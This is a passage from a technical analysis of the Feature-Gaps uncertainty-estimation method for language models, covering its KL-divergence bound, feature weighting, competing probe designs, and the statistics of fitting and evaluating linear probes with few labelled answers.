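$$s^* = \arg\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\text{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big].$$

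The method does not involve searching for this prompt, which would require searching a number of sequences that grows exponentially with their length. The argument depends only on the prompted model having the same weights as the actual one.

Bakman and colleagues give two reasons why a prompt could do so much. The first is theoretical work that treats adding a prompt as a form of fine-tuning. The second is a result that, for any computable function, some Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and some prompt together compute it. The second reason is weak because the result guarantees only that a suitable Transformer exists, and Llama-3.1-8B may not be one.

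*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that more data or higher capacity could reduce. A prompt can supply some facts, but it adds no capacity. If no prompt enables the model to do the arithmetic a question requires, the gap between the model and its perfectly prompted version may be zero even though both answer incorrectly. The approximation is most plausible for questions about a supplied text, where the fact is already in the input and a better instruction might change how the model uses it.

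The formula also requires the same prompt for every input. The contrast for context comprehension violates this because it appends a different reference answer to each context.

### The bound and its proof

To choose a token, a language model multiplies its last-layer hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$ that has one row per token in the vocabulary. The results, $z = Wh$, are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

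$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The perfectly prompted model has a different hidden state, $h^*$, but the same $W$, so its logits are $z^* = Wh^*$. Write $d = z^* - z$ for the difference in logits and $L(z) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the logarithm of the denominator. Then $\ln p_i = z_i - L(z)$, and the KL divergence becomes

$$\text{KL}(p^*\|p) = \sum_i p^*_i d_i + \big[L(z) - L(z^*)\big].$$

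The first term is a weighted average of the entries of $d$. No entry of a vector is larger than the vector's length, so this term is at most $\lVert d \rVert$.

For the second term, the gradient of $L$ is the softmax function. By the mean value theorem, there is a point $c$ on the line between $z$ and $z^*$ where

$$L(z) - L(z^*) = -\,\text{softmax}(c) \cdot d.$$

This is again a weighted average of entries of $d$, with the sign reversed, so it too is at most $\lVert d \rVert$. The sum of both terms is therefore at most $2\lVert d \rVert$. Finally, $d = W(h^* - h)$, and if $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector, then

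$$\text{KL}(p^*\|p) \le 2\,\lVert W \rVert\,\lVert h^* - h \rVert.$$

In the museum example, $d$ is (1.79, 0, −1.79) and has length 2.53. The bound in terms of logits is 5.07, more than five times the true divergence of 0.896.

Other papers prove tighter limits. *DV-Lens* (2026) limits the divergence to twice the largest entry of $d$, which gives 3.58 here. Its proof is shorter. The divergence in one direction is at most the sum of the divergences in both directions, which equals $(p^* - p) \cdot d$. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) proves a limit equal to the smaller of $\lVert d \rVert^2/4$ and $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert d \rVert$, and *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves a limit of half the square of the largest entry of $d$. Both give 1.61.

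Squaring $\lVert d \rVert$ makes the bound much tighter when $\lVert d \rVert$ is small. When $\lVert d \rVert = 0.1$, the bound of Bakman and colleagues limits the divergence to 0.2, while $\lVert d \rVert^2/4$ limits it to 0.0025. But replacing one bound with the other would not change the order of the answers, because both increase with $\lVert d \rVert$.

### Small gaps and large gaps

If the hidden-state gap is small, the model's probabilities are close to those of the perfectly prompted model. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the probabilities move at most half as far as the logits.

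A large gap does not guarantee a large divergence. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives from the gradient of the softmax function. Adding 5 to each of the three logits in the example makes the length of $d$ 8.66 and the bound 17.3, but the divergence is zero.

The matrix $W$ loosens the bound further, because it stretches some directions far more than others. Suppose it stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 0.1, and the two are perpendicular in both hidden states and logits. One answer has a hidden-state gap of 1 along the first direction, and a second answer has a gap of 2 along the second. The second answer has the larger bound, 40 compared with 20, but its divergence may be far smaller. Its logits move by only 0.2, which limits its divergence to 0.01, while the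 first answer's logits move by 10.

Bakman and colleagues argue that estimating the distance is enough, because $2\lVert W \rVert$ is the same for every answer and they only need relative uncertainty. This does not follow from the bound, because ranking answers by an upper limit can give a different order from ranking them by the quantity it limits, as in the example with two directions.

Real hidden states contain information in directions that $W$ barely uses. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits the last token's hidden state into a part that the output matrix weights strongly and a weak remainder. A probe on the remainder alone reached a high AUROC, although a probe on the full hidden state was barely better than one on the strong part. So a gap in the weak part may carry information about correctness, but the KL divergence is a poor explanation of why.

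*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have a small KL divergence and still have dissimilar hidden representations. This theorem supports the point only by analogy, because it compares different models, whereas Feature-Gaps compares two runs of one model with a shared $W$.

A lower limit would complete the argument. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* proves one, after removing any shift common to all logits, but that limit shrinks as the probability of the least likely token falls. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so that probability is at most 1/128,000 and the limit is nearly useless here.

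### From one distance to three features

Nobody can measure $\lVert h^* - h \rVert$ directly, because the perfect prompt is unknown. The next step rewrites it. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and the last hidden state is the sum of these additions. Each addition is in turn a sum of directions $v_i$, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ in the actual run and $\beta_i$ in the ideal one. Both runs use the same network, so the same directions serve for both:

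$$\lVert h^* - h \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i (\beta_i - \alpha_i)\, v_i \Big\rVert.$$

The differences $\beta_i - \alpha_i$ are the feature gaps that give the method its name. The algebra so far holds for any set of directions that spans the space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, some of these directions represent recognisable concepts, such as honesty.

What the method measures differs from this formula in three ways. First, Feature-Gaps measures a feature with a dot product, which equals the coefficient only if the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. For example, $v_1$ = (1, 0) and $v_2$ = (0.5, 0.87) have a dot product of 0.5, so they are not at right angles. The hidden state $2v_1 + v_2$ has coefficients of 2 and 1, but its dot products with the two directions are 2.5 and 2.

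Llama, Mistral and Qwen models rescale the running total before multiplying it by $W$. The proof of the bound requires the hidden state after this rescaling, but the sum over layers requires the hidden state before it. Including the rescaling in the coefficients and directions fixes the formula, but makes each coefficient also depend on the overall length of the hidden state.

The most important difference is that the bound concerns the last layer, while Feature-Gaps takes each activation from a layer chosen for its PRR. Later layers can cancel a gap that exists at an earlier one. If the ideal and actual runs differ by +2 along some direction after layer 14, and later layers add a difference of −2, a reading at layer 14 shows a gap although the last hidden states agree along that direction. Reading from a middle layer may still be the better practice, but the support for this is empirical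 and does not come from the bound. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that a probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA peaked near layer 14 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The sum has thousands of terms, of which Bakman and colleagues keep three. They leave out features on which current models are unlikely to differ from an ideal one, such as grammar. They hypothesize that a model that relies on the context, understands it and honestly reports what it understood should behave much like the ideal model, but the derivation gives no way to check this.

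Using only three features also means that a small distance no longer guarantees a small error. Suppose the directions are at right angles, the gaps in the three chosen features are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a fourth feature, perhaps the ability to count the years between two dates in the text, has a gap of 2. The full distance is 2.03, but the three chosen features give 0.37. The only support for choosing these three is therefore how well the resulting score performs.

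Everything before the choice of features applies to any task, but the features suit only some tasks. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested Feature-Gaps on questions without a supplied text. Context reliance and comprehension don't apply to such questions, so it kept only the honesty feature. It also projected the difference between the hidden states from an honest and a dishonest run of each response, instead of the response's ordinary hidden state. Because this version has only one feature, its results are weak evidence about the three-feature sum.

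### Three weights and one sum

The ideal activations $\beta_i$ are still unknown. Bakman and colleagues assume that each is a fixed multiple of the actual one, $\beta_i = w_i \alpha_i$, and fit the three multiples $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ by minimising the cross-entropy against the correctness labels. In its usual form, this is logistic regression with three inputs:

$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(w_1\alpha_1 + w_2\alpha_2 + w_3\alpha_3 + b).$$

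The paper counts only the three weights. The offset $b$ is a fourth number, which a probability of being right normally requires.

Suppose an answer has activations of 0.8 for honesty, −0.3 for context reliance and 0.5 for comprehension, and that the fitted weights are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 with an offset of −0.2. The sum is

$$0.96 - 0.12 + 0.45 - 0.2 = 1.09,$$

and $\sigma(1.09)$ is about 0.75. The uncertainty score is 0.25, or −1.09 if only the ranking matters.

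During fitting, this answer adds 0.29 to the cross-entropy if its label is "right" and 1.38 if it is "wrong". If it is "wrong", a step of gradient descent subtracts the step size times 0.75 times the corresponding activation from each weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.14, 0.42 and 0.86, the offset becomes −0.27, and the probability that the answer is right falls to 0.72. The weight on context reliance rises because its activation was negative, so a larger weight lowers that probability. Repeating these steps over all labelled answers gives the final weights.

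Removing the offset after the weights are fitted changes the probabilities (here to 0.78) but not the ranking. Fitting without an offset can change the ranking too, because the weights then also have to account for the overall share of right answers. This matters most if the activations are far from zero on average, as dot products with hidden states may well be.

The assumption $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$ is hard to defend as a description of an ideal model. If an answer shows no context reliance, with an activation of 0, the formula sets the ideal model's activation to 0 too, so there is no gap. If the activation is −2 and the weight is 1.5, the ideal activation is −3, so the ideal model would rely on the context even less. Bakman and colleagues say they chose this form for simplicity and that any function could replace it.

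A different assumption leads to the same kind of score with less trouble. Let the ideal activation of each feature be a constant $c_i$, the same for every question. The gap is then $c_i - \alpha_i$, and a weighted sum of the gaps is

$$\sum_i u_i(c_i - \alpha_i) = \text{constant} - \sum_i u_i \alpha_i,$$

which is a linear score with an offset. Answers with weaker activations get higher uncertainty, as one would expect of features that an ideal model has in full.

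However, a weighted sum differs from the length in the bound because a length counts a deviation in either direction as a gap, while opposite deviations can cancel in a sum. For example, if the directions are at right angles, gaps of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 have a length of 0.71 but add up to zero. The labels, not the bound, determine how much an excess in one feature offsets a shortfall in another.

What remains is a linear probe with a tight restriction. If all three activations came from one layer, the score would be a single dot product,

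$$\sum_i w_i (v_i \cdot h) = \Big(\sum_i w_i v_i\Big) \cdot h,$$

and fitting would only choose a direction among the combinations of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. With activations from different layers, the same holds for a probe on those layers joined together. An unrestricted probe can always fit the labelled answers at least as well. The restriction pays off if the three directions contain most of the useful information. Bakman and colleagues themselves report little or no gain in PRR over the best single feature and value the combination mainly for its steadiness.

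### Which sum gives the ranking

Substituting $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$ into the feature gaps gives $(w_i - 1)\alpha_i$, and this is how the last equation of the Feature-Gaps method presents the combination. Ranking by this sum can give a different order from ranking by the sum of $w_i\alpha_i$. With the weights from the example, $w_i - 1$ is 0.2, −0.6 and −0.1, so two of the three features change sign:

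| Answer | Activations | Sum of $w_i\alpha_i$ | Sum of $(w_i - 1)\alpha_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) | 1.61 | −0.29 |
| C | (1.8, −0.3, 0.5) | 2.49 | 0.49 |

The first sum ranks C as the most likely to be right, followed by B and A. The second sum gives a different order under either reading. The order is B, A, C if the sum is a gap, so that higher means more uncertain, and C, A, B if higher means more likely to be right.

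The second sum also depends on the units of the activations. If the activations were all 100 times as large, an unpenalised fit would make the weights 100 times smaller, leaving the sum of $w_i\alpha_i$ unchanged. But each $w_i - 1$ would then be close to −1, so the second sum would be roughly minus the sum of the activations, almost regardless of the weights learned from the labels.

The paper's method section does not specify which sum enters the cross-entropy. If the fit uses $(w_i - 1)\alpha_i$, there is no conflict, because $w_i - 1$ is the fitted coefficient. A problem arises only if a program fits one sum and ranks by the other, so anyone reusing the released code should check that both steps use the same sum. The equation also contains the directions $v_i$, so taken literally it gives a vector rather than a score.

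### Other ways to combine readings

A simple alternative is to train several probes separately and average their outputs. Three probes that give an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average to 0.60. Averaging their log-odds (the values before $\sigma$) gives 0.64. For linear probes on the same hidden state, averaging the log-odds is equivalent to using one linear probe with the average weights. The averaging step has no parameters to fit, but each probe has 4,097 if the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. Because the probes are fitted independently, the average will still respond to the topic of the question if all three probes do, and a good probe gets the same weight as a poor one.

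Joining the features first and fitting one probe on all of them deals with both problems if there are enough labels. The fit can give a redundant feature a small weight and a useless one a weight near zero. Srey and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers this way. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, that means fitting 131,073 numbers. In other probes they joined attention features, which describe how the model distributes its attention over earlier tokens, with the probability of the whole answer, which adds only one weight. They found that adding a different kind of signal helped more than adding more of the same kind.

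Feature-Gaps finds each direction separately, as in averaging, and then learns how to weight them, as in joining. Bakman and colleagues fit the weights on the same labelled answers they used to choose the layers, so the bias from that choice carries over into the weights. Plain averaging avoids this problem. Fitting the weights on separate answers would also avoid it, but would leave fewer labels for each step.

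Braun and colleagues multiply instead of adding. Their U-Lens score is

$$S = A \times \bar{H},$$

where $A$ measures how strongly the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning points along four directions for doubt, and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning. The score has no weights to fit, and it uses no correctness labels.

Multiplying the reading by the entropy avoids the need to put them on a common scale, because changing the units of either one doesn't change the order of the products. Suppose one answer has a reading of 1.0 and an entropy of 0.60 nats, and another has 1.3 and 0.35. The products are 0.60 and 0.46, so the first answer ranks as more uncertain. The sums are 1.60 and 1.65, which rank the second answer as more uncertain. In bits, the entropies are 0.87 and 0.50, so the sums become 1.87 and 1.80 and their order reverses.

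Braun and colleagues pass each of the four readings through the function $\ln(1 + e^x)$, which is always positive, and take the length of the resulting vector. A negative reading for one kind of doubt therefore cannot cancel a positive reading for another, as it could in the Feature-Gaps sum. They also make the four directions perpendicular and scale each to length 1, which removes the double counting that overlapping directions cause.

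The two factors do not necessarily have equal influence. With four directions, the formula keeps $A$ between about 0.63 and 2.63, so $A$ can change the score by a factor of little more than 4, whereas the entropy can fall close to zero. The formula also has no fitted weight to reduce the influence of a factor that works badly on a particular model. For the reasoning model Magistral 1.1, multiplying $A$ by the entropy lowered the average AUROC from 68.5 to 65.7, although for Qwen3.5 the product did better than either factor alone.

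For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the rules need the following quantities from the correctness labels:

| Rule | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| U-Lens product | 0 |
| Feature-Gaps | 3, or 4 with an offset, plus the choice of 3 layers |
| One probe on one layer | 4,097 |
| One layer joined with the answer's probability | 4,098 |
| Three layers joined | 12,289 |
| Average of three probes, each on one layer | 12,291 |
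| All 32 layers joined | 131,073 |

These counts are only a rough guide to how many labels each rule needs. They overstate the need for a 4,097-number probe trained with a strong penalty on large weights, because the penalty greatly limits how freely the probe can fit the labels. The count for Feature-Gaps understates the labels needed to choose layers, because each of the three choices compares 32 candidates on the same few labelled answers.

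## What statistical theory says about fitting with few labels

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,097 parameters to fit, but a small labelled set might contain 64 or 256 answers. Statisticians studied the same imbalance in the 2000s, when tumour researchers measured thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Their results show when so few labels can be enough.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

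With at least as many weights as answers, a linear rule can generally reproduce any labels at all. A theorem that Cover published in 1965 counts the labellings within its reach. For $m$ answers and $N$ weights, including the constant, a linear rule can reproduce

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

of the $2^m$ possible labellings, provided that the hidden states have no accidental alignments. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one answer at a time. If a boundary that separates the earlier answers can pass exactly through the new one, a slight shift to either side allows both labels. If no such boundary can, only one label is possible.

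For the four corners of a square, the formula says that a straight line, which has three weights, can separate the two classes in 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The line fails on the two labellings in which diagonally opposite corners share a label and neighbours differ.

When $m$ is no larger than $N$, the formula gives all $2^m$ labellings, and at $m = 2N$ it gives half of them. A probe with 4,097 weights can therefore reproduce any labelling of 256 answers, so its perfect accuracy on them is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything about correctness. A linear rule with three fixed features and an offset can reproduce only 83,456 of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ labellings of 64 answers, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence that the features contain information about correctness.

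37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a web page on pattern recognition, describes an old rule of thumb, based on this result, of keeping at most half as many features as examples. That would allow 128 features for 256 answers. The rule is crude because it concerns whether a perfect fit could arise by chance, not how well the fitted direction works on new answers.

### The error of the difference in means

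A short calculation gives the quality of the direction fitted by the difference in means. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and each hidden state is its class average plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two class averages and $D$ its squared length.

Each average comes from $n/2$ labelled answers, so its error has a variance of $2/n$ per dimension. The errors of the two averages add up, and the fitted direction is

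$$w = \delta + e,$$

where $e$ has a variance of $4/n$ per dimension. Over $d$ dimensions, the squared length of $e$ comes to about $4d/n$. In many dimensions $e$ is almost at right angles to $\delta$, so by Pythagoras the squared length of $w$ is about $D + 4d/n$. The squared cosine of the angle between the fitted and the true direction is then

$$c^2 \approx \frac{D}{D + 4d/n}.$$

The activations of a random right answer and a random wrong one differ by $c\sqrt{D}$ on average, with a variance of 2. The right answer therefore has the higher activation with probability

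$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(c\sqrt{D/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove the matching formula for accuracy, which for equal classes is $\Phi(c\sqrt{D}/2)$.

Suppose the true direction gives an AUROC of 0.75. Since $\Phi(0.674) = 0.75$, $D$ is 2 × 0.674², or about 0.91. With $d$ = 4,096 and $n$ = 256, $4d/n$ is 64, and the squared cosine is 0.91 / 64.91 = 0.014. The fitted direction is 83 degrees from the true one, and its AUROC on new answers is 0.53.

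This does not show in the probe's readings on the labelled answers. Each labelled answer was included in an average, so its noise is part of $w$ and raises its own reading if it is right, or lowers it if it is wrong. The AUROC on those answers is about $\Phi\big(\sqrt{(D+4d/n)/2}\big)$.

| Dimensions | Labels | Squared cosine | AUROC on the labelled answers | AUROC on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
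| 4,096 | 256 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 256 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In 50 dimensions, cutting the labels from 256 to 64 raises the probe's score on the answers it was fitted on from 0.82 to 0.92, but makes it perform worse on new answers.

The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Reaching an AUROC of 0.70, when 0.75 is the best possible, takes about 6.7 labels per dimension, or 20 labels in three dimensions, 336 in 50 and about 27,500 in 4,096. Unequal classes raise these numbers somewhat. With unequal classes, $4/n$ becomes one over the number of wrong answers plus one over the number of right answers, so labels for 20 wrong and 44 right answers are as useful as about 55 labels split evenly.

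If the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions and the direction of $\delta$ is unknown in advance, no other fitting method does better on average than the difference in means. A probe that works well with a few hundred labels must therefore have an advantage that these assumptions leave out. The useful signal may be concentrated in a few dimensions, which a strong penalty can help the fit exploit, or the probe's direction may come from something other than correctness labels.

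Assuming normal noise is a reasonable start. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) tests formulas of this kind on real data and concludes that normally distributed classes approximate real classification tasks well. The assumption may be a little optimistic if hidden states often take extreme values. In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), test error for a given number of examples per dimension was lowest for normal classes and higher for classes with heavier tails.

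### Counting the dimensions that matter

The assumption of equal noise is much less realistic, and relaxing it changes the result more. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ along direction $j$ and $\sigma_\delta$ along the true direction. Repeating the calculation gives the same formula, with $D$ measured in units of $\sigma_\delta^2$ and $d$ replaced by an effective number of dimensions:

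$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_\delta}\right)^4.$$

A direction with a tenth of the noise along the true direction counts as 0.0001 of a dimension. If 50 directions have full noise and the other 4,046 have a tenth as much, the effective number of dimensions is 50.4, and 256 labels give an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.53. The 50 is only an illustration, but the example shows how a vector of 4,096 numbers can behave like a much shorter one.

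Because of the fourth power, noisy directions can also raise the number of effective dimensions. One direction with three times the noise of the true direction adds 81. Topic or answer length could easily vary that much. If the correctness signal lies in a low-noise part of the hidden state, the difference in means may therefore need more labels than the equal-noise formula predicts. Standardising each number in the hidden state, as Srey and colleagues do, shrinks those that vary a lot and amplifies those that vary little, so its net effect depends on where the signal lies.

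Fan and Fan simulated a case with a concentrated signal, in which about 90 of 4,500 features differed between the classes, many of them only weakly. The training set had 30 examples per class. A rule that used all 4,500 features misclassified 25% of new examples. Keeping only the few features that most clearly separated the training classes reduced the error to 1.3%. On real leukaemia data, with 7,129 genes and 38 training samples, their method kept 11 genes and made one error on 34 test samples.

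This success does not carry over directly to hidden states, because a single number in a hidden state, unlike a gene, is usually not a meaningful unit. Keeping only the best few numbers could therefore discard most of the signal. The equivalent step is to find a few good directions first and then use the labels to choose among them, which is roughly what Feature-Gaps does.

Fan and Fan also prove that almost any randomly chosen direction performs about as well as guessing when the class difference is small relative to the number of dimensions. In their simulation, random directions had an average error of 49.9%. But the random directions Bakman and colleagues tried did better than guessing. This is probably because a few directions carry much of the variation in real hidden states and some of these are related to correctness, so even a random direction picks up part of the signal.

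### What a penalty can and cannot do

Logistic regression also approaches the difference in means as its penalty becomes very strong. *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proves exact error formulas for penalised classifiers on two normally distributed classes and finds that a penalty can in some cases achieve the best possible performance. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* reports that the best penalty for two classes of equal size is infinitely strong at every sample size, at least for squared and hinge loss.

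Fitting without a penalty shows what the penalty prevents. With squared loss, the unpenalised fit gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which estimates how the numbers vary together and corrects for it. When the noise is equal and independent, there is nothing to correct, so the correction only adds error. It multiplies the value inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$ when there are more labels than dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the AUROC on new answers falls as follows:

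| Labels | Difference in means | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 52 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The loss is greatest when the number of labels is close to the number of dimensions, where the fit can only just reproduce every label. Mignacco and colleagues find that the error peaks around this point when the penalty is weak. Reducing hidden states to 50 or 100 dimensions and then fitting an unpenalised probe on about as many labelled answers would produce these conditions.

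*Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) recounts Bickel and Levina's 2004 proof that the error of LDA approaches one half, the same as guessing, as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows. Adding a penalty to the fit doesn't fix this when noise is equal in every dimension. With 4,096 equally noisy dimensions and 256 answers, the noise vectors of different answers are almost at right angles, so every reasonable fit is close to the difference in means, which has an AUROC of 0.53.

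The choice of loss matters little by comparison. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) proves that squared loss is the best choice for separating two normally distributed classes, with or without regularization and for any number of training examples. The cross-entropy loss in logistic regression therefore has no built-in advantage for deciding which answers are wrong.

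The noise in real hidden states is correlated, so an infinitely strong penalty can be too strong. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) compares three rules as the correlation between features rises from 0 to 0.9. LDA's performance hardly changed, while naive Bayes, which ignores correlations much as the difference in means does, got steadily worse. A penalised version of LDA was less sensitive to the correlation than naive Bayes. With a moderate penalty, a probe can learn to subtract a large nuisance signal such as answer length, which a few dozen answers may be enough to estimate, without trying to correct for thousands of small ones. The right strength depends on the data, so the labels must also be used to choose it.

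### The threshold for PCA

PCA on contrast pairs uses no correctness labels, but it still has to find a direction in 4,096 dimensions from a limited number of examples. The standard model for this is the spiked covariance model, in which each example is

$$x = u\,v + \text{noise}.$$

Here $v$ is the direction to find, $u$ is a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is equal in all dimensions. Let $s$ be the squared length of $v$ divided by the noise variance in one dimension. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, proves that when $d$ and $n$ are both large, the squared cosine between the first principal component and $v$ is

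$$\frac{s^2 - d/n}{s^2 + s\,d/n} \quad\text{if } s > \sqrt{d/n}, \qquad\text{and 0 otherwise.}$$

Below the threshold, PCA gives no information about the direction. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) still uses these formulas as the classical benchmark and notes that PCA can fail in this way even when the data are normally distributed.

The threshold helps explain why PCA on ordinary runs did no better than random directions in the comparison by Bakman and colleagues. With $D$ = 0.91, the difference between right and wrong answers adds a variance of only $D/4$, or 0.23 times the noise variance. In 4,096 dimensions with equal noise, PCA would need about 79,000 answers before its first component began to align with that difference.

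Contrast pairs help because an instruction to lie can move a hidden state much further than being wrong does, and because subtraction removes noise that the two runs share. If Zou and colleagues' sign flips reverse every second difference, and the instruction has the same effect on every question, the differences fit Nadler's model exactly, with $u$ equal to +1 or −1. With 256 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, $s$ has to exceed 4, so the average effect has to be more than twice the noise in any single dimension. That threshold is only 1/32 of the total length of the noise.

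Simple averaging of the differences, honest minus lying, does better still under these assumptions. Its squared cosine is $s/(s + d/n)$, with no threshold. For $s$ = 8 in 4,096 dimensions:

| Contrast pairs | Squared cosine, PCA | Squared cosine, average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.11 |

Unlike PCA, averaging uses information about which run was honest. PCA makes more sense if the effect of the instruction changes sign from question to question, because averaging would cancel it out.

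Nadler also shows that the transition has no fixed threshold in finite samples. The first component can suddenly lose the true direction when the strongest chance pattern in the noise becomes stronger than the signal, and it then points in a random direction. One small sample of contrast pairs can therefore give a good direction while another gives a useless one.

Adding contrast pairs takes some computing time but no correctness labels, so researchers can cross the threshold by running more questions. The direction they find may still differ from the correctness direction, however many pairs they use. Even so, it can predict correctness better than a direction fitted on few labels. In the running example, a direction 60 degrees from the true one has a cosine of 0.5 and gives an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.53 from fitting 4,096 equal dimensions to 256 labels.

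### How precisely a small set measures AUROC

Labels also have to measure how well the finished score works. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_r}}.$$

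$Q_1$ is the chance that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty scores than a random right one, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than two random right ones. Hanley and McNeil recommend the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, which depend only on $A$ and work well for score distributions of several shapes.

For 20 wrong and 44 right answers and an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and $A^2$ is 0.5625. The numerator is 0.19 + 0.71 + 3.46 = 4.36 and the denominator is 880, so the standard error, which is the square root of the fraction, is 0.07. A 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 0.89, which covers both a poor score and a very good one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, so with the same share of wrong answers it falls to 0.035 for 256 answers and 0.018 for 1,000.

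Comparing two scores takes many labels. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a researcher needs 652 wrong and 652 right answers for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. That figure assumes that the two scores are tested on different answers. Testing both on the same answers takes fewer labels, because an unusually hard set lowers both AUROCs together. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to use this correlation. If two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.07 and their correlation is 0.6, their difference has a standard error of 0.063, compared with 0.099 for separate sets.

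### Choosing the best of 32 layers

Bakman and colleagues choose a layer for each feature by its PRR on the labelled answers. The same noise affects this choice, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate for AUROC. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.75, measured with a standard error of 0.07. The highest of 32 independent measurements lies about 2.07 standard errors above the average, so the selected layer would appear to have an AUROC of almost 0.90. If all 32 layers were useless, the selected layer would still appear to have an AUROC of about 0.66.

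Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 between layers, the apparent AUROC of the best-scoring layer falls from 0.90 to 0.81, still 0.06 too high. Testing on separate answers removes this inflation from the reported figure, but the chosen layer may still not be the best one. With 64 labels and a correlation of 0.6, a layer with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores higher than one with 0.75 about 22% of the time. With 256 labels, this falls to about 6%.

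The problem is much worse if the labels that choose the layer have also fitted the directions. Take 64 labels and two layers. The first has a real signal ($D$ = 0.91) in 20 effective dimensions, and the second has no signal at all in 50. By the formulas above, difference in means gives these AUROCs:

| | On the labelled answers | On new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with a signal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
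| Layer without a signal | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The useless layer scores higher because its extra dimensions let the probe fit more noise. The honesty and context-reliance directions in Feature-Gaps avoid this problem because they were found without correctness labels. This is an advantage of the method, but it could also have biased one of its comparisons in its favour. If Bakman and colleagues chose the layer for their difference-in-means baseline using the same answers they fitted it to, choosing the layer on other answers might narrow the baseline's gap to Feature-Gaps.

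With 64 labels, cross-validation is a better way to choose a layer than holding back a validation set. A validation set of 16 answers, five of them wrong, gives a standard error of 0.14 on an AUROC of 0.75. Cross-validation splits the answers into five parts, fits a direction in every layer on four of them, scores the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored. The layer with the best average result is then chosen, and its direction is refitted on all the answers. Every label contributes to both the fit and the choice of layer, but no answer is scored during cross-validation by a direction that it helped to fit.

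Choosing among many options by cross-validation can still overfit. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used cross-validation to tune a classifier's settings on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validated error kept falling as the tuning went on, but the true error reached its minimum after 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the later steps fitted the settings to chance patterns in each sample.

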